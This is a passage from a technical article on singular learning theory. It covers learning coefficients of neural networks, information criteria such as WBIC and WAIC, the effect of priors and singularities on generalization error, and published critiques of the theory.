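up to terms smaller than 1/n. For M = N = 100 and H = 10,000, the paper gives 500,000/n for fixed weights and at most about 13,737/n for trained ones.

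The second figure does not follow from Λ at this width. The simplified formula assumes that the network is wide enough to use up monomials of many degrees. With 100 inputs there are 100 linear monomials and 171,700 cubic ones, so 10,000 hidden units do not use up the cubic terms. That would take 515,200 hidden units.

We can evaluate Λ directly instead, a calculation that is not in the paper. Below t = 1/6, the 9,900 cubic monomials that count add 50 · 9,900 · (1 − 6t), and the total falls as t rises. From t = 1/6 onwards they add nothing, and the total rises. The minimum is therefore at t = 1/6:

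10⁶/6 + 50 · 100 · (1 − 2/6) ≈ 166,667 + 3,333 = 170,000.

Kurumadani's rule confirms this. A budget of 1,000,000 buys all 10,000 items at price 1, and the remaining 990,000 buys 330,000 items at price 3. The total is 340,000 items, and half of that is 170,000. A result of 13,737 would require an average price of about 36, but the shop has more than enough items at price 3.

The proven upper bound for trained weights is thus about a third of the error for fixed weights, not a thirty-sixth. The true coefficient may be lower, since Λ is only an upper bound. Watanabe's conclusion that training the input weights reduces the error still holds in this example. It need not hold with a single output and many inputs, where the bound is HN/2, the same as for fixed weights.

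### Estimating the coefficient from data

All these formulas depend on the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) therefore introduced WBIC, an estimate of the stochastic complexity that can be computed without knowledge of the true distribution.

The method raises the likelihood to a power β, called the inverse temperature, before forming the posterior. A β below 1 lets the posterior spread further from the best parameters. The prior volume at loss t has a density of about t^(λ−1), ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying this density by exp(−βnt) gives a gamma distribution, under which nt has mean λ/β. For β = 1/log n, the mean is λ log n, which is the term that appears in F(n). WBIC is the average of the total log loss, −Σ log p(Xᵢ|w), over this tempered posterior. Watanabe proves that it agrees with the negative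 log marginal likelihood up to terms smaller than log n, and that it matches BIC for regular models. It needs samples at only one temperature, whereas standard ways of computing a marginal likelihood need samples at many.

The same distribution has variance λ/β², so β² times the posterior variance of the log-likelihood estimates λ. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, tested this estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and an unknown mixing weight. The data came from a single standard normal distribution, for which the exact coefficient is 0.75, half the regular value of 1.5. Imai ran 1,000 simulations at each sample size and drew the posterior samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The mean estimate was 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1,000. The standard deviation stayed near 0.14 because the estimator's random error shrinks only like 1/√(log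 n). Averaging over several simulated data sets reduces this error much faster than enlarging one data set.

The exact values and bounds can be used in model selection through the singular BIC (sBIC), which Drton and Plummer published in 2017. It replaces d/2 in BIC with learning coefficients. Since a large model's coefficient depends on how small the truth is, sBIC is computed by treating each smaller model as a possible truth and weighting the results by the models' posterior probabilities. When no exact coefficient is available, sBIC can use an upper bound such as Watanabe's.

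Estimating prediction error does not require λ. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) adds to the training loss the average, over the data points, of the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w). Watanabe explains in the 2024 review that this sum estimates the prediction error in both singular and regular models, and that it differs from leave-one-out cross-validation by less than order 1/n.

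### From the 2001 theorem to trained networks

These criteria grew out of the early theorem on F(n). The WBIC paper credits Watanabe's 2001 work with the formula for the average free energy when the model is singular and contains the true distribution. Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, extended this formula from the average to the random value for a single data set. A 2010 paper covered true distributions outside the model, under a condition on the variance of the log loss. Other researchers computed coefficients for normal mixtures, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models, matrix factorization and topic models. By then the theory covered singular models in general, including the three-layer perceptron.

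Wei, Murfet and colleagues later argued in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2022) that degeneracy is an advantage of neural networks. Lau and colleagues (2025) then adapted WBIC to a single trained network. Their estimator draws samples from a tempered posterior confined to the neighbourhood of the trained parameter w*, averages how far the samples' loss exceeds the loss at w*, and multiplies by n/log n. The result estimates the local learning coefficient, which is the value of λ for that neighbourhood alone.

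Kurumadani summarizes the results so far. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates reflect differences in effective complexity between networks trained with different heuristics. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimate throughout the training of transformers, the architecture behind language models, and used its changes to divide training into stages. Many stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's internal computation and behaviour. In a 2024 review, Watanabe connects such work to AI alignment. He explains that many different parameters can give the same network function, so inspecting the parameters alone does not reveal whether a network has learned what its designer intended.

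Networks of this size require a sampler that needs little computation, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that this sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and that tuning it takes a lot of effort without known values to compare against. Exact coefficients for small networks can provide such values.

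## Checking whether the smaller error applies

### Same size, not best size

Under a positive prior, λ is at most d/2, so to leading order a wide network generalizes at least as well as a regular model with the same number of parameters. But it doesn't generalize better than a network with exactly the right number of hidden units.

For tanh units without biases, every correct parameter of the wide network must contain each of the H₀ necessary units at least once, because tanh functions with different input weights cannot replace one another. The loss therefore has curvature in at least (M + N)H₀ directions at every correct parameter. So λ is at least (M + N)H₀/2, which is its exact value for the network without spare units.

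When the smaller error applies, guessing H₀ too high raises the error only a little. In the earlier example, using 20 units instead of the necessary five raises the leading error by at most a quarter, whereas under the regular law it would quadruple.

### A true function that the network cannot represent

Real data rarely come from a small tanh network. In the NIPS 2000 paper, Watanabe extends the bound to true functions outside the model. Let E(k) be the squared error that remains when the best network with k hidden units approximates the true function, and let λ(k) be the perceptron bound with k in place of H₀. With noise of variance 1,

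F(n) ≤ min over k of { nE(k) + λ(k) log n } + constant,

where k runs from 0 to H. Each k corresponds to one way of using the network, in which k units approximate the true function and the other H − k stay near an output of zero.

Raising k by one adds ½·max(M + 1, N) to λ(k). If G(n) has an asymptotic expansion, Watanabe obtains the corresponding bound on the error, E(k) + λ(k)/n, again minimized over k. With 10 inputs and one output, another active unit then lowers the bound only if it reduces the squared error by more than 5.5/n. This threshold falls from 0.00055 at 10,000 samples to 0.0000055 at a million, so the k that minimizes the bound rises as n grows.

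A regular model of the same size would correspond to k = H, where λ(k) = d/2. The minimum over k cannot be higher than the bound at k = H, so Watanabe concludes that the network still has the smaller error. But if every unit improves the approximation, this advantage disappears once n is large enough, because k = H then gives the lowest bound, which is the same as for a regular model.

This also weakens the bound on G(n), because an asymptotic expansion describes large n, where the advantage has disappeared. The bound on F(n) is safer because it holds at every n. F(n) is the sum of the errors from no data up to n − 1 samples, so the bound implies that their average is at most E(k) + (λ(k) log n + constant)/n for every k.

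### A true function close to a singularity

A related problem arises if the network can represent the true function but a smaller network almost can. In 2002, Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, studied it in a model simple enough for exact calculation:

y = a·(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_J e_J(x)) + noise.

The eⱼ are fixed, uncorrelated functions with mean square 1, and the noise has variance 1. (J is N in the paper, but here N is the number of outputs.) The singularities are the parameters with a = 0 or b = 0, all of which give the zero function. The true parameters are a₀/√n and b₀, so the true function approaches zero as n grows but stays about equally hard to distinguish from zero.

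The distance that matters is r = |a₀|·‖b₀‖. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the singular one is r²/(2n).

The yardstick here is stricter than a model of the same size. Setting wⱼ = abⱼ turns the learner into an ordinary linear model with J parameters, one fewer than before, which represents the same functions. Its error is J/(2n) wherever the truth lies. Write the error of the original learner as J(r)/(2n), so that J(r) is an effective number of parameters. At r = 0 it is 1, in agreement with λ = 1/2. Far from the singularity, Watanabe and Amari find

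J(r) = J − (J − 1)(J − 3)/r² + smaller terms.

The paper reports numerical values of J(r) for J from 2 to 6. For J = 2, the singular model has the larger error at every r above 2.8. For J = 3, it has the larger error only between 3.8 and 6.8. For J from 4 to 6, it has the smaller error at every distance. The paper states that this holds for all J ≥ 4. The expansion supports that claim for large r, but at intermediate distances the only evidence is the computed cases.

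The coefficient (J − 1)(J − 3) comes from the prior. A smooth prior on a, combined with a uniform prior on the direction of b, gives equally thick shells around w = 0 roughly equal probability, although their area grows like ‖w‖^(J−1). The density of w is therefore proportional to 1/‖w‖^(J−1), which pulls the Bayesian estimate towards zero. If z is the least-squares estimate of w in units of 1/√n, the Bayesian estimate for large r is about z − (J − 1)z/‖z‖². The pull cancels part of the noise, which lowers J(r) by 2(J − 1)(J − 2)/r², but the bias it introduces raises J(r) by (J − 1)²/r². The net reduction is (J − 1)(J − 3)/r², which is the term in the expansion. When J = 2, the reduction from cancelling noise is zero and only the increase from the bias remains.

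Statisticians call this effect James-Stein shrinkage. In *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in an Empirical Bayes Approach*, Nakajima and Watanabe (2005) treated some of the weights in three-layer linear networks as hyperparameters and found that the resulting estimate is asymptotically a James-Stein estimate.

For a fixed true function with root-mean-square size s, r equals s√n. With J = 2 and s = 0.1, the learner therefore has a smaller error than the linear model until about 780 samples, and a larger one after that. According to the expansion, the increase in error over the linear model is only a hundredth of a parameter at r = 10.

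The problem is worse for model selection. Suppose J = 4 and r = 3. Predicting zero everywhere has an error of 4.5/n, while the full model's error is below 2/n. Yet for large enough n, minimizing the stochastic complexity selects the zero function, because its complexity is r²/2 = 4.5 and the full model's is about ½ log n. Watanabe and Amari conclude that minimizing the stochastic complexity and minimizing the prediction error are different criteria.

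### The prior decides how much the singularity counts

Uniform and Gaussian priors on the weights are positive at singularities, so they meet the condition for the smaller error. Jeffreys' prior does not, because its density is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information matrix's determinant, which is zero at singularities. This prior is attractive because it gives the same predictions whatever coordinates describe the model.

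For three-layer perceptrons with Jeffreys' prior, Watanabe proves that λ = d/2 and m = 1, even if the true parameters are singular. The blow-up of the output weights from the derivation of the bound shows where the saving goes. When the true function is zero, the ratio for the coordinate α was HN/2. Jeffreys' prior contributes a further factor α^(H(M+1)), so the ratio becomes

(HN + H(M + 1))/2 = H(M + N + 1)/2 = d/2.

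This makes predictions worse, but Watanabe recommends the prior for model selection, where the heavier penalty may make it easier to find the true model.

In 2001, Amari, Park and Ozeki made the same comparison on two small models in *Geometrical Singularities in the Neuromanifold of Multilayer Perceptrons*. One is a perceptron with a single hidden unit whose input weights have a known length, so the learner must infer only their direction and the strength of the unit's output. The other is a cone in a space of normal distributions, where the strength is the distance from the tip. In both, the true strength is zero. Each model has d′ + 1 parameters, where d′ is the dimension of the sphere of directions (d in the paper).

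With a uniform prior on the strength, the error is 1/(2n), however many directions there are. With Jeffreys' prior it is (d′ + 1)/(2n), the same as for a regular model. Amari and colleagues call the first result surprising and warn that the uniform prior strongly emphasizes the singularity. Probability concentrates near zero in the same way in the model of Watanabe and Amari. A prior that is flat over the weights is far from flat over the functions that the network computes, and the error at a singularity is small partly because the prior already favored a simple truth.

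### A single best-fitting parameter can do worse than the regular law

Maximum likelihood selects the parameter that fits the training data best, which under Gaussian noise means least squares. In regular models, its error has the same leading term as the Bayesian error, d/(2n). In singular models the two errors differ, and spare units can be a disadvantage under maximum likelihood.

*Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* (Fukumizu, 1999) showed that the expected error of maximum likelihood in three-layer linear networks exceeds the usual asymptotic value if a smaller network could represent the target. The size of the error depends on the rank of the target map. *On the Problem in Model Selection of Neural Network Regression* (Hagiwara, 2002) considered networks fitted by least squares to pure Gaussian noise. These networks overfit more than a regular model,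 with lower expected training error and higher expected generalization error. Hagiwara measured generalization with fresh noise at the training inputs, not at new inputs.

In the cone model, the best-fitting strength in each direction fits some of the noise, which looks like a gain, and maximum likelihood picks the direction with the largest gain. For large d′, Amari and colleagues obtain an error of about c²d′/(2n(1 + c²)), where c sets the cone's width. The error under maximum likelihood can therefore still be below the regular value, but it grows with the number of directions, while the Bayesian error under the uniform prior stays at 1/(2n).

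With tanh units, the gain from fitting noise can even grow without limit. The likelihood ratio measures this gain as the amount by which the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter exceeds that at the truth. In a regular model, the ratio stays bounded in probability as n grows. Fukumizu, in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one input the ratio diverges if there is any spare hidden unit. With two or more spare units, it reaches at least the order of log n with a probability that does not vanish.

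Two spare units are enough because the difference of two steep tanh functions is a bump, which the network can place over any short interval of inputs. If the inputs are split into m intervals, the fit between the noise and a bump on each interval is nearly an independent standard normal variable. The largest of m such variables is about √(2 log m), and the log likelihood ratio is half its square, or log m. Fukumizu's proof lets m grow as a small power of n, so the log likelihood ratio is of order log n.

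These bumps require ever steeper units and therefore unbounded weights, but Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded parameter region. If the theorem's conditions hold, the inequality nKₙ ≥ ½nK − ½A² from its proof limits the likelihood ratio to ½A², whose average stays bounded. The two theories therefore differ partly because they allow different weights. The likelihood ratio also measures how closely the network fits the training noise, not its prediction error.

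### Gradient training and finite samples

Watanabe's theorem describes exact Bayesian prediction for a fixed network as the number of samples goes to infinity. Practitioners train one set of weights by gradient descent, often with fewer samples than parameters. Researchers dispute how much the theorem explains about such networks.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize well from little data even though they can also fit random labels. Skalse notes that classical learning theory already guarantees good prediction in the limit of infinite data. With little data, the outcome depends on which functions the learner favours, and hence on the prior and the map from parameters to functions, but Skalse says singular learning theory abstracts from both. Skalse does not object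 that networks are trained by gradient descent, regarding it as empirically close to Bayesian sampling.

Skalse's counterexample is a learner for polynomials up to degree four, whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters. Given the single data point (1, 1), it is supposed to favour x⁴ over simpler functions, because more directions in parameter space leave x⁴ unchanged. But with inputs spread over an interval, the learning coefficient λ is 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant function 1, because each coefficient of the polynomial adds ½ to λ whether or not its true value is zero. The multiplicity is 7 for x⁴ and 11 for the constant, which slightly favours the constant.

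Still, a low λ need not mean a simple function. In the one-parameter family f(x) = −s³ + (1 + s³)x⁴, the function x⁴ has λ = 1/6 at s = 0, while the simpler constant function 1 has λ = 1/2 at s = −1.

In a comment on the post, Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objected that λ is a function of the true distribution, the prior and the parameter map, so the theory does take them into account. That is correct, but the general theorem does not determine whether λ is small for a given network and task. Someone has to calculate it, as Watanabe did for perceptrons. Another reply described essentially that case, arguing that if a narrow network generates the data, a wider one has many ways to represent it and learns it more easily. Skalse answered that this assumes small networks can represent the functions we meet in the world.

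Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, separated two questions in a reply that Skalse accepted as an exact statement of the criticism. The first is how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalize well at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit and the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, and Murfet agrees that the theory has no deep answer to it. In an interview with Filan (2024), *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet added that applying predictions about Bayesian learning to gradient training is not yet theoretically justified. Experiments are also needed to check whether the asymptotic formulas hold at realistic sample sizes, because the theory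 does not specify the lower-order terms.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob doubts that the formulas hold at realistic sizes, even for exact Bayesian learning. Vaintrob points out that the theory keeps the number of parameters fixed while n grows, and that in the worst case the number of samples the guarantee needs is exponential in the number of parameters. A real loss is also only nearly singular. Vaintrob's example is a linear network that learns to write a large matrix as a product of two others. In trained networks, the singular values of such matrices fall off gradually, roughly as a power law. Setting the small ones to zero and applying the singular theory gives the wrong growth rate for the stochastic complexity.

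Watanabe and Amari's result helps explain this failure. A component of size s counts as zero while s√n is small and as an ordinary parameter once s√n is large. When component sizes decline gradually, many components fall between these two cases at any n. By contrast, the true map in Watanabe's 2007 numerical check had a rank of exactly three, and the formula came within about 5 per cent of the measured error.

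### A guarantee without an optimizer

A theorem from December 2025 avoids both the posterior and the large-sample limit. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, consider a learner that draws a parameter at random from all those that fit the training data exactly. With probability 1, its generalization error is exactly zero once

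n ≥ (dimension of the parameter space) − (dimension of the set of correct parameters) + 1.

In the proof, each new data point adds an equation, which lowers by at least one the dimension of the set of wrong parameters that still fit the data. After enough points, this set has a lower dimension than the set of correct parameters, so a random draw lands in it with probability zero.

For a three-layer perceptron with biases, including output biases, the theorem gives a threshold of at most H₀(M + 1) + N(H + 1) + 1 samples. The earlier example with 20 hidden units has 241 parameters, including the output bias. Setting the output weights of the 15 spare units to zero frees their other 165 parameters. This leaves 76 dimensions, so the threshold is 77 samples. Twice the simple bound on λ is 75, and the output bias accounts for the other dimension. The theorem uses only the dimension of the correct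 set, so the crossings that can lower λ further don't affect the threshold.

Its assumptions are strong:

- The data contain no noise, and the model can represent the true function exactly.
- The network is analytic in its parameters and inputs, which excludes ReLU units, and the parameters lie in a bounded region.
- The inputs have a continuous distribution.
- The learner draws from a distribution that has a density over the parameters that fit.

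The last assumption replaces the optimizer, but gradient descent may not draw parameters in this way. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments in which the two behave similarly. They also tested the threshold on deep linear networks by guessing weights at random until the training loss fell below 0.01, and the test losses were consistent with the threshold. Random guessing took too much computation for an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, so their main test used the Adam optimizer instead.

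This result differs from Watanabe's most in its condition on noise. When the data are noisy, a parameter that fits every training point also fits the noise, whereas the Bayesian prediction averages over parameters that fit the data only approximately.
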